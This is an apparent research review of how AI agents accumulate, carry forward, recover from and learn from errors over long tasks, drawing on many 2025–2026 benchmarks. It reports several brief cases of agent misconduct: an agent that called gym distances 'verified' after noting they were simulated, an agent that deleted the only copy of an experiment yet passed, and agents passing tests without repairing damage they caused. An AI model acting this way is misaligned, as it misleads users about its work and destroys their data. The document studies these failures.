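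Language models begin as imitators, because they are first trained to continue text that people wrote. A context full of a model's own mistakes could be unfamiliar to it, as the edge of the road is to a driving model trained only on good driving. But a commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text needn't lead to false text. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, including those that went wrong, so the assumptions behind quadratic error growth fit today's reasoning models less well than they fit a pure imitator.

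### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a perfect imitator can still go wrong. In its example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that observes only the expert's choices and their results correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

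Then the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that this box contains the prize, whichever one it picked. The true probability is still one half. With $\theta$ for the prize's location and $a$ for the chosen box,

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

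The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model chose without knowing $\theta$. The choice carries no information about the boxes, though what the model finds inside does. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion. It does not arise if the model can see everything the expert saw, or if its observations reveal $\theta$.

In the shop, the agent can't see what an experienced bookkeeper would know. People who write sales reports usually know what their columns mean, so the word "dollars" in a human report is good evidence about the unit. But the agent was guessing when it wrote "dollars". If it treats the word as if a bookkeeper had written it, it will become more confident about the unit without having learned anything. This argument is theoretical, though, and we can't tell from the two boxes how strongly real language models make this mistake.

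### Errors in the context

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether errors in the context cause further errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added that number to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, so the models only had to repeat an easy step.

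Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without thinking first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn separately by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so a model could score full marks for a turn even if that previous total was wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn on this measure, which contradicts the simple model's constant $p$.

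To test whether a longer context alone explained the fall, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the artificial history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. With the number of turns fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, in which seeing its own earlier errors makes a model more likely to make new ones.

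Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors to it. This may be because self-conditioning and in-context learning come from the same ability. A model that is good at picking up patterns from its context may also pick up a pattern of wrong sums.

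Thinking before answering removed the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may have handled each turn independently, because the software removed their earlier thinking from the context and their new thinking did not refer to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not eliminate self-conditioning.

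The researchers also tried to limit the damage without using thinking models, by applying a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer as they shortened the window. The task suits this fix unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from the past. In the shop, the window might drop the row with the overpriced cable.

When told to check their previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking, just as models can make errors when revising a finished answer.

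### Carrying a wrong value forward

A model can also spread a mistake without making another one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. It made no counting errors in 20 runs.

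Serval then changed one of the model's earlier counts, around step 100, to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. Each new count was still one more than the last, so every later update was correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though every later count was wrong. The agent's "dollars" error works the same way, since every later report will have the wrong unit even if the arithmetic is careful.

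When the software stated the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. It gave one reminder after the first error. Eight of the 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. The model's own wrong counts were still in the context and often influenced it more than the correction did. The reminders came from a program that knew the true count, and an agent doing real work may not have such a program.

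Serval's experiment also shows that errors can become more common late in a task without earlier errors to trigger them. The rate at which the model made its first mistake in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The error rate also rose among steps with no previous error of any kind, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Those are very few errors, but a plausible explanation for the rise is that later in the ledger, the model had more codes to remember and some of the repeats were much further apart.

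### From running sums to real work

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from GAIA, which tests general assistants, ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. By their estimate, about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

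These percentages don't show that one mistake causes the next. Nobody altered the agents' histories, so a single misunderstanding at the start could have produced every mistake in a run. The sample also contained only failed runs, so it left out agents that made an early mistake and then carried on normally.

The controlled experiments support a firmer but narrower conclusion, that errors in the context cause further errors in some models when they answer without thinking, at least on simple repetitive tasks. The models tested date from 2025, and agents that think before they act may be much less vulnerable. However, the thinking models in the running-sum test had little reason to revisit their old answers, whereas an agent three hours into a project has to use the files, notes and half-finished work that its earlier actions produced.

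Zhao proposes a test that would come closer to such work. Researchers would stop the same task at several lengths, run each version repeatedly and insert errors along the way. They could then see whether the errors spread, whether the agent recovers, or whether the later parts are simply harder.

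## How often do agents recover from their mistakes during a task?

An agent recovers from a mistake if it notices the error while still working, repairs the consequences and reaches its goal. In the shop, that would mean correcting the March total before reporting it. An agent that recovers reliably can complete its tasks despite a fairly high error rate, whereas one that never recovers has to be almost perfect.

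### Repair or lasting damage

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails irreversibly with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. In the shop, the run becomes contaminated when the agent reads the prices as dollars, and it fails if the manager orders new stock based on the report.

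If the task goes on long enough, every error ends in either repair or failure. The chance that it ends in repair is

$$\frac{r}{r+b}$$

If errors are rare, the run is clean most of the time, and the failure rate per step is roughly

$$q \cdot \frac{b}{r+b}$$

Suppose $q = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$. With $r = 0.5$, the agent repairs five errors out of six and makes about one fatal error in 300 steps. With $r = 0.05$, it repairs one in three and makes about one fatal error in 75 steps. These step counts are approximate because they ignore the steps a run spends contaminated. The exact average times to failure are 310 and 85 steps. Without better repair, the agent would have to make a quarter as many errors to get from 75 steps to 300.

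Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example with an error rate of 3% and a 5% chance per step that an unrepaired error becomes fatal. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 in this example increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

The model treats all errors alike, which can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose half of an agent's errors produce an error message, and it repairs those with $r = 0.5$. The other half are silent, and it never repairs them. Using the average $r$ of 0.25, the model predicts one fatal error in 175 steps. The true rate is about one in 86, because every silent error eventually becomes fatal. So we need to know which errors agents repair as well as how many.

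### One error or the whole task

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted individual errors in recorded runs. In their main set, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 were tested on OSWorld, which has agents use desktop applications and browsers. The agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors without help, typically within two steps. In the three-state model, that share corresponds to $r/(r+b)$, so $r$ would be about 1.2 times $b$. The match is loose because some errors left unrepaired at the end of a run might not have been fatal.

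The newer Claude model repaired 65.9% of its errors, and the older one repaired 45.6%. The gap was about as large on tasks where all three models had made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it.

On web tasks, a different agent, built on GPT-5, repaired only 32.8% of 201 errors. The records of those runs had no screenshots, so the count may miss repairs that left no evidence in the text. Because of these differences, the lower rate doesn't show that errors are harder to recover from on websites than on desktops.

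Agents rarely completed a task when they repaired only some of their errors. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every labelled error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. At a repair rate of 55% per error, an agent that makes three errors will repair all of them only about one time in six, if repairs are independent.

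Rahman, Kim and colleagues (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026) measured recovery by whether the agent eventually solved the task. They studied 2,518 runs by agents built on model families including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Almost three quarters of the runs were tasks in a command-line terminal, and the rest were software repairs and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a marked mistake.

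Rahman and colleagues' results differ from Duan and colleagues' partly because the two studies defined mistakes differently. Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that were wrong given the available evidence and led the task away from any path to a solution. Duan and colleagues also counted slips such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar, which the agent noticed on the next step. However, the 69.5% figure excludes the roughly 43% of failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' study that had no single turning point.

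Mistakes also came in clusters. On terminal tasks, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Self-conditioning could contribute to that, but so could a hard stretch of the task or a bad plan that the agent keeps following.

### Errors with and without a signal

The highest recovery rates come from tasks in which software reports failures to the agent. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models simulated business tasks, such as scheduling repairs or preparing financial records. The software checked each operation against the business rules and could return a diagnosis. On the smallest tasks, models that failed a check passed one for the same goal within seven more tries 87.9% of the time.

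On the largest tasks, which needed about 16 times as much interaction with tools, the rate fell to 73.0%. The drop ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 to 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Length alone may not explain the decline, because larger tasks also had more steps that depended on one another, and the software summarised the context once it reached 200,000 tokens. Either could have made recovery harder.

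Even with a 73% recovery rate, the models met an average of only 46.8% of their goals on the largest tasks. In more than half of the failed runs that ended with a final answer, the model had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had over half of its tool calls left. A failed check can prompt an agent to try again, but the agent may get no error message about a goal it never attempted.

Tools can also return wrong results without an error message. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan (2026) that planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. The March total of 1.3 million dollars is an error of the second kind.

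Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. On software repairs, the agents' reasoning didn't identify the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to the environment, where tests expose errors and confirm fixes. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, and the researchers didn't test agents on the same task with and without good feedback.

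Agents sometimes fail to use evidence of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In other runs, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the new plan relied on the same false belief that had caused the loop.

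None of the agents' responses in these runs fully removed the error. The researchers selected failed runs and traced the error that led to each failure, so the result doesn't measure how often agents recover in general. It is more useful as a description of how recovery fails.

### Starting from someone else's mistake

Agents make different errors at different times, so their recovery rates are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the state of a task just after a mistake and having several models continue from there.

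*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) used 129 errors that ten open models had made in customer service, software operations and personal apps. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message. Twelve models then continued from the saved states, usually with another model's history in their context.

A model recovered completely only if it undid the error, left other protected data intact and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely 16% of the time unaided and 27% with a repair plan. The average across all models was 2% unaided and 5% with a plan.

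But many of these errors had no known fix. Of the 129, 57 had been shown to be fixable and 15 unfixable, while the other 57 were undetermined. In one unfixable case, a user wanted to add a stock to a watchlist and the agent placed an order to buy it instead. The system could cancel the order but not erase it, so no model could restore the original state. GPT-6.1-sol attempted 37 of the fixable errors and, with a plan, completely recovered from 54% of them. In a separate experiment with three runs per error, its recovery rate was 26% unaided and 59% with a plan.

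Being told about an error made little difference to most models. In 1,437 runs per condition, the models corrected 28 errors unaided, 33 when told that an error had occurred, 33 when told where it was, and 151 when given a plan. Tyen and colleagues found that models could often fix a reasoning error once they knew its location. An agent also has to work out what its action changed and how to reverse it, which may be why knowing the location helped less here.

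Dokme and colleagues also show that an agent can finish a task without repairing the damage. On fixable errors in customer service, GPT-5.5 working unaided passed the task's original test in 36 of 54 runs but corrected the error in none. A measure based only on task success would count those 36 runs as recoveries. Rahman and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still passed.

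The results may understate what these models can do, because the researchers ran the newest OpenAI models with low reasoning effort and switched thinking off in the Qwen3 models. More thinking might help, as it did with self-conditioning.

The saved states also show a weakness in the three-state model, which gives an unrepaired error the same chance of becoming fatal at every step. Dokme and colleagues checked 30 errors to see when repair became impossible. Nine were impossible to repair as soon as the agent had acted, while 14 could still be repaired at the end of the run. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the other seven. Better repair can't help with the first nine, which the agent could only have avoided.

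In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents repair errors that have had time to spread. They took failed runs by six desktop agents, including ones built on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and created 2,250 starting points between 0 and 25 steps after a mistake. Agents then continued from these points without being warned of the mistake. For any combination of agent and starting point, they noticed at most 44.0% of the errors and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three tries.

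Those errors were unusually hard to recover from, because the researchers chose mistakes that an agent had failed to undo. The median annotated error took 17 steps to become evident, and the agents had access to only their 20 most recent screenshots. But inherited histories don't fully explain the low rates. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks in a related benchmark when it started fresh, but detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

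| Study | Agents and tasks | Who identified the errors | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five models, simulated business work | Software checks | Passing a failed check within seven more tries | 87.9% on small tasks, 73.0% on large ones |
| Duan and colleagues | Three models, desktop tasks | Two models, then human reviewers | Repairing a single error | 54.8% |
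| Duan and colleagues | GPT-5, web tasks | Two models, then human reviewers | Repairing a single error | 32.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Many models, mostly terminal tasks | Human annotators | Solving the task after a first mistake | 30.5% |
| Dokme and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol, customer service and software operations | Software and an AI scan, with human review of doubtful cases | Undoing the error, finishing the task and telling any user | 16% unaided |
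| Hu and colleagues | Six agents, desktop tasks | Comparison with known correct values, then human reviewers | Finishing the task in at least one of three tries | At most 25.5% |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because they measure different skills. An agent could repair most of its visible errors, as in Liu and colleagues' study, and still fail most tasks because of an error that gives no visible sign.

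The measured recovery rate can also depend on who or what labels the errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. The best scores were 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on terminal tasks, so recovery rates based only on a model's labels deserve caution. This applies to Wang and colleagues' analysis, because they used Claude to label the errors and report no human check of a sample. In runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time, although the two labels are defined slightly differently.

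### Getting better at recovery

An agent may improve at recovery within a single run. Duan and colleagues found that after repairing one error, an agent repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have learned from the first repair, which was still recorded in the run's history. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has fixed an error of an easy type will probably fix the next one without having learned anything.

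Training provides better evidence that recovery can improve. Hu and colleagues built a set of 8,577 examples from the failed runs of several agents. They restarted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, after a mistake and gave it a hint about the faulty step. If it still failed, they added evidence of the error and named the data the error had affected. They kept a continuation only if a program confirmed that it completed the task, and used a different model when Qwen couldn't complete it. Then they removed the hints and trained Qwen on the continuations they had kept, to teach it to find and repair errors without being told about them.

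On tasks not used in training, the share of errors the model detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Its average score for completed parts of the task more than tripled, from 5.0% to 16.1%, but remained low. As with SCoRe, the training depended on verified feedback.

The model also got better at tasks that didn't start with an error. On MyPCBench, it solved 24.5% of tasks in at least one of three tries, up from 9.2% before training. On Odysseys, another test of long computer tasks, the share rose by about 11 points to 34.9%. The training tasks were combinations of MyPCBench tasks, so the Odysseys result is better evidence of transfer. Some of that gain may come from recovering from new mistakes, and some from extra practice at long computer tasks.

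## Do agents improve when they repeat similar tasks?

An agent that never notices its mistake in the March report could still do better in April if it retains something useful from March. Rising scores alone can't show the manager that this happened, since easier questions or luck could also explain them. The agent's best score so far will tend to rise with more attempts even if it remembers nothing.

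### Measuring the gain from experience

To measure the gain, Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same tasks with and without its history. The gain on task $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{sf}}$ is the stateful system's score and $r_t^{\text{sl}}$ is the stateless one's. Easy questions in June raise both scores, so they don't produce a gain by themselves.

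Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks. A system that scores 90% without experience can gain at most 10 points, while one that scores 20% can gain 80. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the stateless score and the highest possible score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

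In their database task, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$. Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, so its normalised gain was

$$\frac{0.551 - 0.205}{1 - 0.205} \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of the headroom. No system could realistically reach 100%. That would take right answers with no queries at all, and even an agent that knows the database well usually needs one query to look up a number.

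An agent can improve on similar tasks without learning from mistakes. For example, an agent that remembers a table's layout will need fewer queries later, even if it never misread the table.

### What six kinds of work showed

Continual Learning Bench has 301 tasks in six sequences. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but shouldn't know from training. Agents get a score after each sales forecast and see how each poker hand turns out, but they get no score in the disease studies.

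The largest overall gain in the paper was 25.4% of the headroom. It came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Dividing the paper's totals by the number of tasks gives the averages for each sequence:

| Sequence | What the agent could learn | Without experience | With experience | Highest possible | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | How demand grows for each product type and city | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
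| Database questions | Table layout, units and codes | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software bug fixes | Where things are in the code and how to test them | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease survival estimates | Which traits predict survival across studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

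Sales forecasting accounts for much of the overall gain, and the other five sequences show an average gain of only 16%. The sales agent sees one store's figures for one year at a time, so a system that keeps the earlier years has more data. Much of the radio monitoring task is remembering transmitters that have gone quiet. The disease and poker tasks require the agent to infer something that no single observation reveals, and the gains on those tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

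The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but its results with GPT-5.4 don't show this for every system. Full history gained 20.1%, compared with 8.6% for ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each task, and 7.8% for a notepad that the model edits itself. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 20.2%. The margins of error are also wide, and they don't account for chance variation in the stateless baseline, which the researchers ran only once per task.

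Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard listed the same 12 systems on 25 November 2026, with slightly different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 24.1% both with full history and in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 gained 22.4% with Mem0 and 18.9% with full history. The newest Claude model on the list was Opus 4.7, so these results don't show how well the models released later in 2026 learn.

Experience can also make a system worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started every hand afresh. Five of the 12 systems in the paper won less with experience than without. This may be because the opponent changes strategy four times during the sequence, so a note that was correct about one strategy can mislead the agent after the opponent changes to another.

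### Old beliefs and new rules

Halfway through the database task, after question 20, the software migrates the database to a new layout. For example, it adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old price column in place. Queries that use the old column still run, so the agent gets no error message to show that its knowledge is out of date.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly kept early false beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the shop, an agent told that its total is wrong might check the dates and the addition but never question the unit. They don't say how often this happened, though, and their detailed examples show different failures.

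In one of them, an agent overreacted to its latest result. After a sales forecast scored 0.945, the agent decided it had predicted too many king-size beds for New York and forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. That round scored 0.936. The agent then decided it had predicted too few, and its next forecast for the same bed rose from 321 to 580 a year.

In another case, an agent failed to use what it had already seen. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the latest study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Although earlier studies had included those variables, the agent decided the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same estimate.

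So an agent can fail to learn by holding on to a belief too firmly, by dropping it too quickly, or by not recognising that it applies. We can't tell from a low gain which of these happened.

### Ten rounds of a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether agents get better with practice at the complicated card-based board game of the same name. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to play it well. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test.

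An agent plays the same part ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its result is the better of the last two. It can complete up to 21 objectives but has to discover them through play. The software compacts the agent's context several times during each playthrough, so the agent depends on summaries and its own notes to retain what it has learned.

Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this result with a shorter run, in which the same model gets only two playthroughs and is told to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is how many more objectives the model completes after the practice rounds. The comparison slightly understates learning, because the model in the shorter run can still learn from its first playthrough before the second.

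Epoch AI's launch analysis, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, reported that scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert human's. In July 2026, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. But by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two or three more.

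That is real progress, but the figure for Opus 5.5 comes from one experimental setting, and settings can affect scores on this test considerably. When Epoch AI compacted GPT-5.5's context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window, the score rose by 13.3 percentage points. That is equivalent to completing nearly three more objectives, about as many as most frontier models gained from practice.

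Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study. They played through a text interface with almost the same information as the agents, for $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI says frontier models now beat the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

It is harder to say whether people learn faster. Epoch AI compared each person's final two playthroughs with their first two, because each person has only one first playthrough. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which might have made them less careful and their improvement look larger. However, Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that people had tried earnestly from the start.

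Scores jumped with GPT-6 Astra, partly because it exploited a card that lets a player bypass much of the game's planning, such as managing fatigue and choosing efficient routes. The best human player had used the card too, and earlier models had played it without realising its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026, arguing that the test should measure learning of the whole game rather than the discovery of "one weird trick".

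The ban makes sense for measuring general skill at the game. But working out that a familiar card is much stronger than it looks is also learning from experience, so the new rules exclude one real kind of improvement. Epoch AI found that the ban had no significant effect on the scores of several other leading models.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the test in July 2026. It praised the game as a benchmark but argued that the set-up made it harder for agents to learn. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditor suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

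Epoch AI declined the first two suggestions because it wants to measure whether models can organise their notes and cope with compaction without help. It tried 18 playthroughs but stopped because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot. It accepted that the test probably understates how much these models can learn. A low score therefore shows that a model learned little with this software, but it might have learned more with better note-taking tools.

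### Learning within a long task

Agents can also practise by making many attempts at one large task. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has 134 such tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. Agents can run unlimited local tests and submit their work to a hidden judge, which may return a score, a verdict or a diagnosis.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows the curve

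$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve levels off at, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit is very good, but a best-so-far score can never fall, so the fit alone isn't evidence of learning.

The better evidence comes from comparing continuous work with repeated fresh starts. Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve hours for each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything wiped in between, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the fresh starts averaged 36.1. Since both conditions used the same amount of time, extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

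The 6.9-point gain still combines two effects, because a fresh start removes both what the agent has learned and its half-finished work. If a program takes five hours to write, a two-hour attempt can't finish it, even if there is little to learn. A comparison that kept the files but removed the history could help separate these effects.

In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions over 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Those 27, together with the automatic evaluations, raised the score from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge scored parts of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the objects' speed and separation were weak. It then concentrated on those estimates and raised their score from 64.2 to 89.0 within 17 submissions. A single overall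 score would have made the weak part harder to find.

A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token window, even though it could keep files in both cases. This fits with the strong results for full history in Continual Learning Bench.

*EdgeBench* also claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures speed as the points a model gains in two hours on 18 tasks where different models' first attempts scored about the same. But a newer model with a similar first score might still have more good ideas to try, and would then improve faster even if it learned nothing from the feedback. The researchers ran the comparison with fresh starts only on Opus 4.8, so the trend may reflect better problem-solving as well as better learning.

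ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can learn the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, the benchmark's levels unlock in order, later levels build on what the agent found out earlier, and the feedback shows progress without explaining failures. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's context-management features.

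The same model produced both scores, so how the software handles context probably strongly affects how well an agent can use what it has seen. But neither score shows how much the agent improved by learning. To measure that, the foundation would also need to test the agent with its memory wiped between levels.

### Starting faster without finishing better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory of earlier tasks. Five agents worked through short series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. Stateful agents kept their conversation, code and results from earlier problems, while stateless agents started each problem with no memory and an empty workspace. Agents could check their solutions on development data but never saw their scores on the hidden test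 data.

The researchers measured the quality of the final solution and also how quickly an agent found good ones. For speed, they averaged the best hidden score so far over the time budget $B$:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\, t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

where $r_j$ is the hidden score of solution $j$ and $t_j$ is the time the agent produced it. Suppose two agents each submit one solution, and both solutions score 0.8. If one agent submits after 5 minutes and the other after 20, their values of $U$ are 0.67 and 0.27. Experience can therefore produce a large gain in speed and no gain in the final result.

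This is roughly what happened. All gains below are in points out of 100:

| Agent's model | Final score without experience | Gain in speed measure | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Stateful agents were ahead by 24 points on average a quarter of the way to the deadline, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. Qin and colleagues found that the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner or starting with a better one. After they adjusted for both, the gain was negative for every agent, so experience didn't help agents improve a solution they already had.

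Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better on average, but its median gain was just 1.3 points, so large gains on a few problems raised the average. The two strongest models had less room to improve, though still about 20 points, and they ended slightly lower with experience. Most comparisons use a single pair of runs, so small differences in the final score could be due to chance.

The gain from experience also depends on the time limit. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol had 15, 30 or 60 minutes for each problem, and the gain in its final score shrank as the time increased. An agent without experience can rediscover what it needs if it has enough time. Knowing that the unit is cents would save the shop's agent several queries, but a careful agent without that knowledge might work it out again every month.

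Keeping experience also led some agents to apply an old lesson where it didn't fit, and others to replace a good solution with one that looked better only on the development data. Qin and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption in a workspace could affect many later tasks, but their series had only three to five problems, too few to show whether such errors build up.

### Learning from a failed attempt

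*Continual Learning Exam* gives agents a chance to learn directly from failure. It has 120 sequences of office work with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Each of 17 combinations of model and agent software ran twice. In one run, agents had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed could revise its work once. It was told which broad category of requirements it had missed, but it didn't see the individual requirements or the right answer.

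The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt and 47.7% with feedback and a retry. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, and 16 of the 17 systems improved. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more than Opus 5, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

These improvements combine the effects of feedback and a second try. An agent might pass on its second try even without being told what was wrong. The systems also kept their notes and skills from one sequence to the next in both runs, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of that experience. The paper says that measuring it would require a version that resets the agent before each sequence.

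The later levels can't fill the gap either. With feedback, Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of sequences and all five in 23%. It passed the second level 66% of the times it reached it, the third 69%, the fourth 85% and the fifth 70%. The rise up to the fourth level isn't clear evidence of learning, because the agent reaches that level only in sequences where it has already done well. Those sequences may be easier, which could produce the same pattern, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall.

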